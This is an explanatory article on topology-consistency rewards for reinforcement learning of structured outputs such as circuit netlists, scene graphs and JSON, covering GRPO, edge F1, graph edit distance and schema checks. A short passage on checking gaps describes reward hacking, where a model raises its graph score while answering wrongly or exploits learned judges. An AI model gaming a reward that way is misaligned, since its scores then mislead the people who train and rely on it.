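# Topology-consistency rewards in reinforcement learning for structured outputs: how they are defined and when they help

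## What a topology-consistency reward is

A topology-consistency reward is a score used to train language models to produce structured output. Structured output is text that a program can parse into parts and relations, such as a circuit description or a list of graph edges. To compute the score, a program extracts the connections from the model's text and checks them against something assumed to be correct. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Most of these rewards date from 2025 and 2026, and researchers have tried them mainly on small open models.

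Circuits show why such a score is useful. *Circuit-Think* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to turn pictures of circuits into netlists, the text files that circuit simulators read. One of its examples has two transistors, M1 and M2, and five ports: supply, ground, an input (Vin), an output and a bias voltage (Vb). Each line of the netlist names a component and the nodes its terminals touch, and terminals with the same node name are connected. The line for the lower transistor is `M1 node4 node3 node5 NMOS`, which puts its gate on node4, where the input arrives. If a model writes `node2` for the gate instead, it still names every component correctly and gets 24 of the netlist's 25 fields right. But node2 carries the bias voltage, so the input no longer connects to any component and the circuit is useless.

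Models do make this kind of mistake. *NetlistBench* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,342 netlist tasks with reasoning turned off. All six read component parameters almost perfectly (99% to 100%). Finding a terminal's neighbours was harder because the wiring is only implicit in node names scattered across the file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 97% on this task, and no other model scored above 20%. Reasoning closed much of the gap. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 12% to 93% on the same questions with its thinking mode on. Long edits remained difficult. When one instruction chained fifteen dependent changes, no model scored above 34% without reasoning, and Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning passed 54% of a 28-case sample.

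### Structured output as a graph

A graph is a set of items, called nodes, and the connections between them, called edges. Edges may have a direction, a label or a weight. For one of their checks, Ma and colleagues turn a netlist into a graph with a node for each device, a node for each electrical junction, and an edge for each terminal, labelled with the terminal's role. The mistake above moves a single edge in that graph. A scene graph describes a photograph. *Compile Scene Graphs with Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents each object as a node and each relation, such as "riding" or "under", as a directed edge from one object to another.

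Topology is which nodes connect to which, regardless of position or drawing style. Moving a transistor across the page doesn't change a circuit's topology, but reading two wires that merely cross as a junction does. *SINA* (Aldowaish et al., 2026) describes a schematic-reading pipeline with a dedicated step for telling crossings from connections.

The same topology can also be written in many ways. The seven lines of the two-transistor netlist can appear in 5,040 orders, and the five arbitrary node names can be assigned in 120 ways, which makes 604,800 different texts for one circuit. To decide whether two texts describe the same topology, a program has to look for a renaming that turns one graph into the other. This is called a test of graph isomorphism, and Aldowaish and colleagues used it to validate their netlists.

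### What supervised fine-tuning leaves out

The usual way to teach a model an output format is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to reproduce example outputs token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DiagramNet*, a project on reading block diagrams of chips, write the loss that SFT minimises as

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P(y_i \mid X_v, X_t, y_{<i}; \Theta)$$

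where $X_v$ is the image, $X_t$ the instruction, $y_i$ the $i$-th token of the example answer, $y_{<i}$ the tokens before it, and $\Theta$ the model's parameters. The sum has one term per token and no term for the graph. Chen and colleagues object to exactly this: all output tokens carry equal weight, and nothing in the loss measures how good the finished scene graph is.

Tokens have equal weight, but a token adds more to the loss when the model gives it a lower probability. The loss doesn't account for how much a wrong token would affect the circuit. If the model gives the right node for M1's gate a probability of one half, that token adds $-\ln 0.5$, or about 0.69, to the loss. The model incurs the same loss if it is equally unsure whether the line for Vb or the line for the supply comes first, even though the gate connection determines whether the circuit works and the line order has no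 effect on it. The loss therefore penalises any probability the model gives to a correct netlist in a different order, because that probability is not given to the example.

Developers can reduce the ordering problem by adopting a convention (Lou and colleagues list components from left to right and top to bottom), but this doesn't help with the wrong gate. Also, because $y_{<i}$ always comes from the example, the model never continues from its own mistakes during SFT.

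### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs, a scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with one formula, in which a multiplier scales each token's effect on the model's parameters. The multiplier is always 1 in SFT, while in reinforcement learning it depends on the reward and can be negative.

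The scorer grades finished text, so the score can be anything a program can calculate, including a count of correct edges, which the SFT loss can't express. A verifiable reward comes from a fixed program rather than a second neural network trained as a judge. The mathematics system *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses about the simplest verifiable reward possible, which is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the known answer and −1 if it isn't. Its developers avoided learned judges because models tend to find ways to exploit them.

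The approach became prominent with DeepSeek-R1. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a base model without supervised fine-tuning (SFT), using rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. They attributed the success to hard questions, enough computing power and a reliable verifier. They also acknowledged that the finished R1 was weak at structured output, but thought a training environment for it would not be hard to build. For graphs, parsing an answer and comparing edges is fairly easy, but choosing the reward for a partly correct graph is harder, and designs differ in how they do it.

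Most topology-reward projects run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes occasionally. *GRAIN* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains a model to extract graphs from prose. It begins with a short SFT stage on graphs of at most 14 nodes, so that the model learns the required format before any scoring starts.

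### GRPO, step by step

Nearly all the work on topology rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, originally using a learned reward model to score outputs. Older methods train an extra network to estimate the model's expected score on each prompt. GRPO replaces that estimate with the average score of a group of attempts at the same prompt.

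The model first writes several outputs for the same prompt. Chen and colleagues sample 8, *DAPO* 16 and *DeepSeekMath* 64. A program then tries to parse each one into a graph. Text that will not parse usually gets a fixed low score at this point, an arrangement known as a validity gate. The program scores the graphs that survive, and each output $i$ receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

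Here $r_i$ is the output's reward and $G$ is the number of outputs in the group. The advantage is positive when the output's reward is above the group's average.

For example, suppose a correct netlist earns 1, a netlist with one misplaced wire earns 0.8, and unparseable text earns 0. Early in training, a group of four might score 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0. The mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.38, so the advantages are 0.91, 0.39, 0.39 and −1.69. Training reinforces the two faulty circuits because they scored higher than the unparseable text. Later, when the model no longer writes unparseable text, a group might score 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. The correct circuit then gets an advantage of 1.73 and each faulty one gets −0.58, so training now penalizes the same mistake even though the scoring rule hasn't changed.

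GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, so, like SFT, it does not single out the faulty field directly, but the comparison between outputs does. Suppose the four netlists in the later group are identical up to M1's gate, where one has node4 and three have node2. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so if the outputs are equally long, the updates from the shared text cancel. The remaining update at the gate makes node4 more likely and node2 less likely.

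The update itself has two brakes. For each token, training maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

averaged over the tokens and the group. The ratio $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the sample. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a narrow band. With the common setting $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token that began at a probability of 0.01 earns nothing more once it passes 0.012. The second term charges the model for drifting away from a frozen reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the price. Not everyone keeps this charge. The *DAPO* team dropped it on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from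 where it started, and Chen and colleagues got better scene graphs without it.

If every output in a group gets the same reward, whether all are perfect or all are hopeless, every numerator in the advantage formula is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The denominator is also zero, so implementations such as the one in *OR Else* (2026) add a small constant to it. *DAPO* keeps sampling and discards prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong. Adding this filter as the last of several changes raised its competition score from 42 to 50.

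For graphs, the case where every attempt fails matters more. On a dense drawing, every attempt may have at least one wire wrong, so a reward given only for a perfect graph would be zero for all of them. A graded score can still distinguish one wrong wire from ten. Its drawback is that dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences. Scores of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 produce the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1, ignoring the small constant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the general bias, in which prompts whose outputs hardly differ get inflated advantages. A little noise in a graded reward can therefore cause fairly large updates in no useful direction.

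### Three things to check the structure against

The most direct check compares the output with a reference graph, which comes from human annotators or from the program that generated the example. Yuan and colleagues build their training texts by inserting a known graph into a story template, so the correct edges are known. This comparison catches the misplaced gate and any other departure from the drawing. However, it requires a reference, and in design work, where many different circuits may meet one specification, it would penalize a good answer for differing from the stored one.

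When no reference is available, a reward can check the output against rules instead. *PCBSchemaGen* (Zou, Han and colleagues, 2026) has no model answers for its printed circuit board tasks, so it defines correctness through physical constraints on real chip packages and pin assignments. Some rules are invariants, properties that every correct output must share. In the two-transistor circuit, a rule that every port must connect to a component would catch the opening mistake, because Vin is alone on node4. But if the two gates were swapped, so that Vin drove M2 and Vb drove M1, the circuit would pass this rule even though it doesn't match the drawing.

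A reward can also compare the output with the model's own stated reasoning. The *Circuit-Think* model lists the connections it has found before it writes the netlist, and one part of its reward measures how far the list and the netlist agree. This part needs no annotation and catches mistakes in carrying the listed connections over to the netlist, but it can't catch a misread drawing, because the list and the netlist will then contain the same error. Jiang and colleagues therefore give it half the weight of a separate reward that compares the netlist with a reference.

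The gaps in these checks matter because training reinforces whatever scores well. This can lead to reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without getting better at the task the reward was meant to measure. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (Liu, Ou and colleagues, 2026) rewards models for laying out their reasoning as a well-formed graph, and warns that a model could improve its graph score while giving wrong answers.

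### A name that has not settled

*DiagramNet* (May 2026) uses the term "topology-consistency reinforcement learning", which is not yet standard. Chen and colleagues call their rewards "graph-centric", and Yuan and colleagues call theirs a "Structure Invariance Reward", but both compare output with a reference graph much as *DiagramNet* does. The "graph consistency reward" in *Circuit-Think* has the most similar name, but it measures consistency between reasoning and answer. Liu and colleagues use "topology-aware" for rules about the shape of the reasoning, and *SARL* (2026) rewards "reasoning topology" without reference answers.

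## How agreement between two graphs is scored

To score a predicted graph against a reference, a program parses the text into nodes and edges, matches predicted nodes to reference nodes, compares the edges, and outputs a number. Researchers in language processing encountered most of the difficulties years ago, when grading parsers that turn a sentence into a graph of its meaning. Cai and Knight (2013), in *Smatch*, proposed a widely used metric for grading these parsers. Opitz (2023), in *SMATCH++*, split the metric into similar stages and found that choices made before any edges are compared can change the score by more than 20 points out of 100.

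The example throughout this section is a reference graph with five nodes and five directed edges: A→B, B→C, B→D, C→E and D→E. It could describe a process that starts at A, splits into two branches at B and finishes at E. One faulty prediction reverses the last edge to E→D. Another has the right shape but swaps the names A and E.

### From text to a set of edges

Parsing should remove differences that carry no meaning. Smatch compares graphs in Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation for sentence meaning, and its original program changes all text to lower case and turns inverted relations the right way round. Opitz found that this was not enough, because the AMR guidelines let an annotator write a location either as one edge or as an extra node with two edges. When Opitz rewrote a standard set of human-made graphs in the longer form, they scored only 73.9 out of 100 against the originals,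 although every pair meant the same thing. An automatic parser's score fell from 81.4 to 60.9 when only the reference graphs were rewritten. Converting both sides to the longer form before scoring raised these scores to 100 and 82.8.

A scoring method also needs a rule for repeated relations, because some parsers write the same relation twice. The original Smatch program keeps both copies, while a program that stores edges as a set automatically drops the duplicate.

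The designer also has to decide when two edges count as the same. If direction doesn't matter, the prediction with the reversed edge gets a perfect score. An edge's weight can also be part of the comparison. Yuan and colleagues store each edge as a source, a target and a weight, so a road with the right endpoints but the wrong length gets no credit.

Larger units make the score stricter. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin et al., 2026) trains small models to write proofs as graphs, and its unit is a whole proof step, meaning a conclusion with all its premises. The example has four steps: B from A, C from B, D from B, and E from C and D. Reversing the last edge changes the premises of both D and E, so only two of the four steps still match. The prediction scores 0.5 by steps and 0.8 by single edges.

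### Deciding which node is which

Alignment is easy when both graphs use the same identifiers, because node B in the predicted graph corresponds to node B in the reference. Some of Yuan and colleagues' training stories give a place several names, but their training environment maps each name to its node. In the proofs in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, the starting facts have fixed identifiers, but the model numbers its own intermediate conclusions, and the reward formula compares those numbers as written. A correctly structured proof would lose credit if the model numbered two conclusions in the opposite order from the reference.

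Objects in a photograph have no agreed identifiers. Chen and colleagues pair them by bipartite matching, which gives each predicted object at most one partner in the reference and makes the total cost of the pairs as low as possible. In one version of their reward, pairing predicted object $i$ with reference object $j$ costs

$$\lambda_1\big(1-\text{sim}(c_i,\tilde c_j)\big)+\lambda_2\big(1-\text{IoU}(b_i,\tilde b_j)\big)+\lambda_3\lVert b_i-\tilde b_j\rVert_1$$

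$c$ is an object's label and $b$ is its bounding box. The first term is small when the labels have similar meanings. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The third term is the distance between the boxes' coordinates, and the $\lambda$ values are weights. The Hungarian method finds the pairing with the smallest total in time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes, according to *Approximating the Graph Edit Distance with Compact Neighborhood Representations* (2023).

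This cost does not depend on the edges. That works for photographs, where position tells two dogs apart, but not when the names are arbitrary and the nodes carry no other information. The prediction with swapped names consists of E→B, B→C, B→D, C→A and D→A. It shares two of its five edges with the reference, so it scores 0.4. The two graphs are isomorphic, because exchanging A and E in the prediction makes all five edges match. The low score is right if A stands for "receive order" and E for "send invoice", since the prediction then starts the process with the invoice. If the model made up the letters itself, the prediction is correct and should score 1.

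Because node names are arbitrary, Smatch takes the best score over all one-to-one pairings of nodes. Cai and Knight illustrate this with "the boy wants to go", which has six relations in their notation (counting statements such as "b is a boy"), and "the boy wants the football", which has five. Each graph has three nodes, so there are six possible pairings. Four relations match under the best pairing, for a score of 0.73, and none match under the worst.

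Trying every pairing becomes impractical as graphs grow. Two graphs with five nodes each allow 120 pairings, but the largest graphs in Cai and Knight's study had 29 nodes, and two graphs of that size allow about 9 × 10³⁰. They proved that finding the best pairing is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every input. One alternative is hill-climbing, which starts from some pairing, makes whichever single change improves the score most, and stops when no change helps. From one random start, hill-climbing found the best score in 66.5% of their comparisons. When they started by pairing nodes with the same concept and added four random restarts, it found the best score every time, taking 28 seconds for 200 pairs of graphs, compared with 50 seconds for an exact solver.

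A search that stops early can only understate agreement, so a reward based on it may score a correct graph below 1. It may also score the same graph differently on different runs. *SemBleu* (2019) reports that published Smatch scores used different numbers of restarts. GRPO magnifies this noise when the outputs in a group are nearly equal. Opitz notes that hill-climbing can't show how far its answer is from the best one, and found that exact solving was feasible on a standard AMR test set.

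Matching nodes by their neighbourhoods takes less computation. Zeng, Tung and colleagues (2009), in *Comparing Stars*, break each graph into "stars", each a node and its immediate neighbours. They count the edits needed to turn one star into another, then use bipartite matching to pair the stars with the fewest total edits. A simplified version, which describes each node only by its numbers of incoming and outgoing edges, solves the swapped-names example. Reference node A and predicted node E both have no incoming edges and one outgoing edge, so the method pairs them. It also pairs the other nodes with their counterparts, which raises the score from 0.4 to 1.

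The same method does worse on the prediction with the reversed edge, because every node's edge counts can match even when the graphs differ. In that prediction D has two edges in and none out, like E in the reference, so the method pairs them. It pairs every node with one that has identical counts, for a total mismatch of zero, but only three of the five edges then agree. The score is 0.6, whereas keeping the original names would give 0.8.

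Circuits allow a shortcut, because usually only the wires have arbitrary names. *Weave* (Gulgonul, 2026) describes a program that turns netlists into drawings and checks each drawing by reading it back. The check groups component pins by the wire that joins them and compares the groups. In the two-transistor circuit from the previous section, the input port and M1's gate should form one group, whatever the name of the node between them. Moving the gate to the bias node leaves the input port in a group by itself and adds a pin to the bias node's group, so the check detects the error without searching over names.

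### Edge scores

After alignment, let $E$ be the set of reference edges and $\hat E$ the set of predicted edges. Precision is the share of predicted edges that are right, and recall is the share of reference edges that the model found:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|\hat E\cap E|}{|\hat E|}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|\hat E\cap E|}{|E|}$$

Adding edges never lowers recall, so recall alone gives a model no reason to leave out a doubtful edge. Precision alone has the opposite fault and can reward a model for writing only the one edge it is sure of. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

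$$F_1=\frac{2\,|\hat E\cap E|}{|\hat E|+|E|}$$

Statisticians know this expression as the Dice coefficient, so edge F1 and Dice are the same number. The Jaccard index instead divides the shared edges by all distinct edges in either graph:

$$J=\frac{|\hat E\cap E|}{|\hat E\cup E|}=\frac{F_1}{2-F_1}$$

Exact match is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise. All these measures need a convention for empty graphs, where a denominator can be zero. The table shows their scores for four faulty versions of the example. Its last column gives the number of edge deletions and insertions needed to repair the graph without changing node names.

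| Prediction | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard | Exact match | Edge edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D→E reversed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0 | 2 |
| D→E missing | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| A→C added | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0 | 1 |
| Names A and E swapped | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 | 6 |

A reversed edge lowers F1 more than a missing one because it counts as both a wrong edge and an omission. F1 therefore gives some incentive to leave out an edge whose direction is uncertain. If the other four edges are certain to be correct, including a best guess for the last one raises expected F1 only when the guess has more than about a 44% chance of being right.

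F1 and Jaccard always rank outputs in the same order, but the gaps between scores differ. Reversing an edge in a perfect graph lowers F1 by 0.20 and Jaccard by 0.33. Near a perfect score, Jaccard falls about twice as fast as F1.

### Graph edit distance

Graph edit distance measures disagreement by the cheapest way to turn one graph into the other:

$$\text{GED}(G,H)=\min_{(e_1,\dots,e_k)}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}c(e_i)$$

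The minimum is taken over every sequence of edits $e_1,\dots,e_k$ that turns $G$ into a graph isomorphic to $H$, and $c(e_i)$ is the cost of an edit. Blumenthal (2019), in *New Techniques for Graph Edit Distance Computation*, lists six kinds of edit: inserting, deleting or relabelling a node or an edge. Each can have its own cost, so a designer could give a lost ground connection a higher cost than a lost label.

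If each edge deletion or insertion counts as 1, reversing the last edge gives a distance of 2, because it takes one deletion and one insertion. Swapping the names gives a distance of 6 if the names are fixed, 2 if relabelling a node counts as 1, and 0 if names are ignored.

When the names are fixed and every edge edit costs 1, the distance is just the number of edges that appear in only one of the graphs. F1 then follows directly from it:

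$$F_1=1-\frac{\text{GED}}{|\hat E|+|E|}$$

For the reversed edge this is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. Yuan and colleagues chose Jaccard over edit distance partly because edit distance is NP-hard, meaning that no known method computes it quickly for every pair of graphs. The hard part is searching for an alignment, but their environment has already aligned the names, so a simple edge edit distance is as easy to compute as Jaccard.

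Zeng and colleagues proved that edit distance is NP-hard to compute by linking it to the problem of deciding whether one graph contains another, which was already known to be NP-complete. If the larger graph contains the smaller, deleting the surplus nodes and edges turns the larger into the smaller. The distance then equals the difference in their numbers of nodes plus the difference in their numbers of edges. If the larger graph doesn't contain the smaller, the distance is greater. Anyone who could compute edit distance quickly could therefore also test for containment quickly.

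Blumenthal showed that both computing and approximating graph edit distance are NP-hard even for unlabelled graphs in which no node has more than two connections. In 2009, Zeng and colleagues put the practical limit of the usual exact search at about 12 nodes, and Blumenthal's 2019 thesis still described exact methods as workable only for very small graphs.

The usual approximation turns the problem into node matching. *Computing Optimal Assignments in Linear Time for Approximate Graph Matching* (2019) describes Riesen and Bunke's version, in which the cost of pairing two nodes includes an estimate for the edges around them. The lowest-cost pairing implies a full list of edits that turn one graph into the other, so their total cost is either equal to the true distance or higher. In the reversed-edge example, matching nodes by incoming and outgoing edges, as above, gives four edits when two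 are enough.

Some methods also produce a lower bound. In the same example, the node counts match, so the lower bound is 0, while the upper bound is 4 and the true distance is 2. A reward based on either bound would give this graph the wrong score. For outputs with a few dozen nodes and agreed names, a set comparison avoids this problem.

### Graph invariants

A graph invariant is a quantity that doesn't change when the nodes get new names, so two graphs can be compared by it without any alignment. The number of connected components, meaning separate pieces, is one. Another is the number of independent cycles, which for an undirected graph is

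$$\text{edges}-\text{nodes}+\text{components}$$

The example has 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 loop, which runs through B, C, E and D. Swapping A and E leaves this count at 1, as it should. Reversing the last edge also leaves it at 1, because the formula ignores direction.

The eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian carry more information. The Laplacian is a matrix with each node's number of connections on the diagonal and −1 wherever two nodes are connected. It has one eigenvalue per node, and together they summarise the matrix regardless of the order of the nodes. For the example they are 0, 0.83, 2, 2.69 and 4.48, and the number of zeros equals the number of components. A missing edge would change these values, but the reversal again would not.

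Different graphs can share invariants because a few numbers don't determine every connection. For example, five different undirected graphs have five nodes, five edges, one component and one cycle. A longer list of numbers, such as the Laplacian eigenvalues, distinguishes more graphs, but not all of them. Two different graphs with six nodes and seven edges both have the eigenvalues 0, 0.76, 2, 3, 3 and 5.24. The first is a triangle and a square that share one corner. The second, which contains no triangle, has two nodes that both connect to the same three others, and a sixth node attached to one of those three.

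Counts that include direction can fail in the same way. The reversed-edge prediction from the neighbourhood matching example has the same collection of incoming and outgoing edge counts as the reference. Comparing invariants can prove that two graphs are different, but not that they are the same. Invariants are useful for quick rejection, and for structures such as CAD solids, where the number of holes or pieces is part of the specification.

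### Partial credit during training

The choice between F1 and exact match changes what a model learns. Suppose the model writes four graphs for the example prompt. Two have one reversed edge each, one has A and E swapped, and one is correct. The table gives each output's GRPO advantage under both scores.

| Output | F1 | Advantage with F1 | Exact match | Advantage with exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
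| One edge reversed | 0.8 | 0.23 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Another edge reversed | 0.8 | 0.23 | 0 | −0.58 |
| A and E swapped | 0.4 | −1.61 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Perfect | 1.0 | 1.15 | 1 | 1.73 |

Exact match gives only the perfect graph a positive advantage and scores the three faulty graphs the same. F1 distinguishes small errors from large ones, but it also gives two of the faulty graphs a slightly positive advantage. Jaccard reduces their advantage to 0.08 and raises the perfect graph's to 1.33.

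The table also shows that poor alignment can penalize a correct graph. If the names are arbitrary, the swapped graph is correct, but name-by-name F1 gives it the most negative advantage in the group. With proper alignment, it would score 1, and the advantages would be −1 for each graph with a reversed edge and 1 for each correct graph.

If an output with two reversed edges, which has an F1 of 0.6, replaces the perfect one, exact match gives every output 0 and the group provides no signal. With F1, the model can still move towards the better attempts, because the advantages are 0.90 for each graph with one reversed edge, −0.30 for the graph with two and −1.51 for the graph with swapped names.

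Groups like this become more common as graphs grow. If a model gets each edge right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it writes a perfect 5-edge graph 59% of the time and a perfect 40-edge graph 1.5% of the time. With eight attempts per group, almost every group for the 5-edge graph contains a perfect attempt, but 89% of groups for the 40-edge graph contain none. Researchers use the term "sparse" for a reward that is nearly always zero.

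Similar figures come from tasks without graphs. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) calculates that if 10% of attempts succeed, 43% of groups of eight give no signal under a pass-or-fail reward. In its own training data, 18% of groups had no successful attempt. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) describes a question-answering system whose exact-match reward stayed at zero throughout a run of several hundred steps. After a switch to F1 on the words of the answer, the average reward was 0.23 by the fifth step. This shows that the signal returned, but not how much the system eventually improved.

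Language researchers used a graded graph score as a reward before GRPO existed. In *Rewarding Smatch*, Naseem, Shah and colleagues (2019) first trained an AMR parser on example actions. They then let it sample graphs and rewarded each one by its Smatch score minus the score of the parser's default output. The overall Smatch score rose from 73.6 to 75.5. Rewarding the finished graph suited the task because AMR data doesn't record which word produced which node, so the example actions depended on imperfect automatic guesses.

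Senatorov and colleagues provide newer evidence that partial credit can lead to fully correct graphs. Their proof reward includes $3F_1-1.5$ for the steps, but their test counts a proof only if every part is right. Reinforcement learning raised the average share of fully correct proofs across four small models from 48% to 61% on the logic benchmark ProofWriter, and from 9% to 13% on a harder set of science proofs. They didn't train the same models with an exact-match reward, so some of the gain may come from other parts of the reinforcement learning stage.

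Another of their tests, on arithmetic problems, showed no benefit. The reward included a count of intermediate values shared with the reference, along with rewards for a valid format and a correct final answer. Removing the count changed average accuracy from 43.9% to 44.0%, well within the variation between runs. The count compared node values and ignored edges, so the result is little evidence about edge F1. It does show that rewarding similarity to a reference can add nothing when other parts of the reward already guide the model.

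If the proof reward, $3F_1-1.5$, were the only reward, GRPO would produce the same advantages as with plain $F_1$, so the factor of 3 has an effect only when other rewards are added to it.

### When high overlap hides a wrong graph

F1 gives every edge the same weight, even though more depends on some edges than on others. Removing either D→E or A→B from the example gives an F1 of 0.89. Without D→E, A still leads to E through C, but without A→B, A no longer leads anywhere. The graph with the reversed edge scores 0.8, and its process finishes at D instead of E.

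Yuan and colleagues measured this gap by training a version of their model without the structural reward and testing how well it extracted graphs from 2,760 questions. Its edge F1 was 95%, but only 63% of the graphs were completely right. Their full system's edge F1 was less than 4 points higher, at 98.7%, but it got 97.3% of graphs completely right, a gain of 34 points.

An average score also doesn't show which kinds of edge improved. In *Rewarding Smatch*, the overall score rose while the score for nodes with more than one incoming edge fell from 59 to 56. The boy in "the boy wants to go" is such a node, because he both wants and goes, and so is E in the five-node example. Each figure comes from a single selected model, so the 3-point drop may be partly chance. Anchiêta, Cabezudo and Pardo (2019), in *SEMA*, argue more broadly that Smatch ignores how the parts of a graph depend on each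 other and so masks several kinds of parser error.

Exact match is the better test for deciding whether to use an output. For example, a circuit drawing made from a netlist would be no use with only 95% of its wires right. Gulgonul's converter tries progressively simpler layouts and keeps the first whose connections all match the original netlist, which worked for 3,060 of 3,460 circuits.

A training reward can combine the two measures by adding the exact-match score to F1. For the group in the table, this gives rewards of 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 2. The advantages become −0.33 for each output with a reversed edge, −1 for the one with swapped names and 1.67 for the perfect graph, so training no longer reinforces near misses when the group contains a perfect answer. If no output is perfect, the exact-match bonus is zero for all of them and F1 ranks them as before. Yuan and colleagues' reward has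 a similar form, but it gives the bonus for a correct final answer to the question and uses the Jaccard index for partial credit.

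## JSON schemas: rewards that check form but not relations

Edge scores need a reference graph. A simpler structural reward checks only an output's form: whether it parses, and whether it has the right fields, types and nesting. Most of this work uses JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields, lists and nested objects. The five-node example could look like this in JSON:

```json
{
  "nodes": ["A", "B", "C", "D", "E"],
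  "edges": [
    {"from": "A", "to": "B"},
    {"from": "B", "to": "C"},
    {"from": "B", "to": "D"},
    {"from": "C", "to": "E"},
    {"from": "D", "to": "E"}
  ]
}
```

### What a schema can express

A JSON schema is a separate file of rules for a JSON document. The keyword `type` restricts a value to text, a number, a list or an object, `properties` sets rules for each named field, and `required` lists the fields that must appear. In an example from JSON Schema (2022), the project behind the format, the rule `{"required": ["name"]}` accepts `{"name": "Bob"}` and rejects `{"fullName": "Bob"}`. It also accepts the bare text `"Bob"`, because `required` applies only to objects, so the project advises combining it with `type`.

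A schema for the graph could require a list of nodes and a list of edges, with a `from` and a `to` for every edge. If the designer knows the node names in advance, an `enum` rule can restrict both ends of every edge to the letters A to E. But five nodes allow 20 directed edges between different nodes, so more than a million sets of edges (2²⁰) satisfy this schema. A validity reward gives all of them the same score, including the graph with the reversed edge and a graph with no edges.

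If node names vary from one output to the next, the schema can't even check that each edge ends at a listed node. The current draft of the standard, the IETF's *JSON Schema* (2026), presents this limit as a benefit because validation is quick when it never involves looking up data elsewhere in the same document. JSON Schema's documentation acknowledges that a schema can't capture some relationships between data elements, and says that complex formats will probably need a second check in a general-purpose programming language.

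### Rewarding validity alone

In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models mainly to write any valid JSON for a given schema. They collected 108,528 schema files from GitHub and a public schema store, and kept 40,706 after removing broken ones. The schemas average about 36,000 characters and nearly 17 levels of nesting. Neither automatic generators nor prompted models could produce enough valid examples for schemas this complex. This made supervised fine-tuning (SFT) difficult, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a validator to check the model's outputs.

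A pass-or-fail validator gives a sparse reward on such schemas, because one misplaced bracket makes the whole output invalid. Lu and colleagues replaced it with the share of tokens that are correct, so an output with 10 faulty tokens out of 200 would earn 0.95. If the text doesn't parse, their validator splits it at the error, pads the break and checks the rest. They added a learned reward model to this score. They also had the model being trained write comments about the structure alongside the fields, and the validator ignores these comments.

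Llama 3.1 8B wrote valid JSON for 64.3% of complex schemas before training, 74.6% after SFT and 90.5% after reinforcement learning. The 15.9-point gain over SFT is the improvement of "up to 16%" that the paper lists among its contributions. Llama 3.2 3B rose from 49.8% to 71.7% after SFT and 82.3% after reinforcement learning.

Partial credit accounts for only some of this. In shorter runs with the 3B model, a pass-or-fail reward raised the overall benchmark score from 28.5% to 31.2%. Adding the fine-grained validator raised it to 35.6%, while adding the comments instead raised it to 44.9%. The comments, which plan the structure, helped about three times as much as the validator.

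Most values in these tasks have no correct answer, since the model can invent them. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tests content better, because a model has to choose functions and fill in their arguments. On its live test, the 8B model scored 70.1% after reinforcement learning and 52.7% after SFT. Its score for recognising requests that no available function could serve changed most, from 25.5% to 65.7%, while its score on simple calls stayed at 72.1%. The 3B model did worse after reinforcement learning (57.0%) than after SFT (64.1%), so learning to satisfy schemas did not reliably teach the models to fill them correctly.

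### Separating form from content

Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write recipes as JSON. Their reward has five parts:

$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{valid}} + 1.0\,R_{\text{struct}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{correct}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{length}}$$

The validity part is 1 if the text parses, and the structure part is 1 if every required field name appears. The format part rewards a marked code block. The correctness part is an F1 score for overlap with the reference content, and the length part is a small penalty for outputs outside a set range. The table shows the results when Hu and Wu removed one part at a time.

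| Reward | Valid JSON | Structural accuracy | Content accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five parts | 92.1% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Without validity | 68.3% | 85.2% | 83.0% |
| Without structure | 90.5% | 45.6% | 85.0% |
| Without format | 88.2% | 87.1% | 84.2% |

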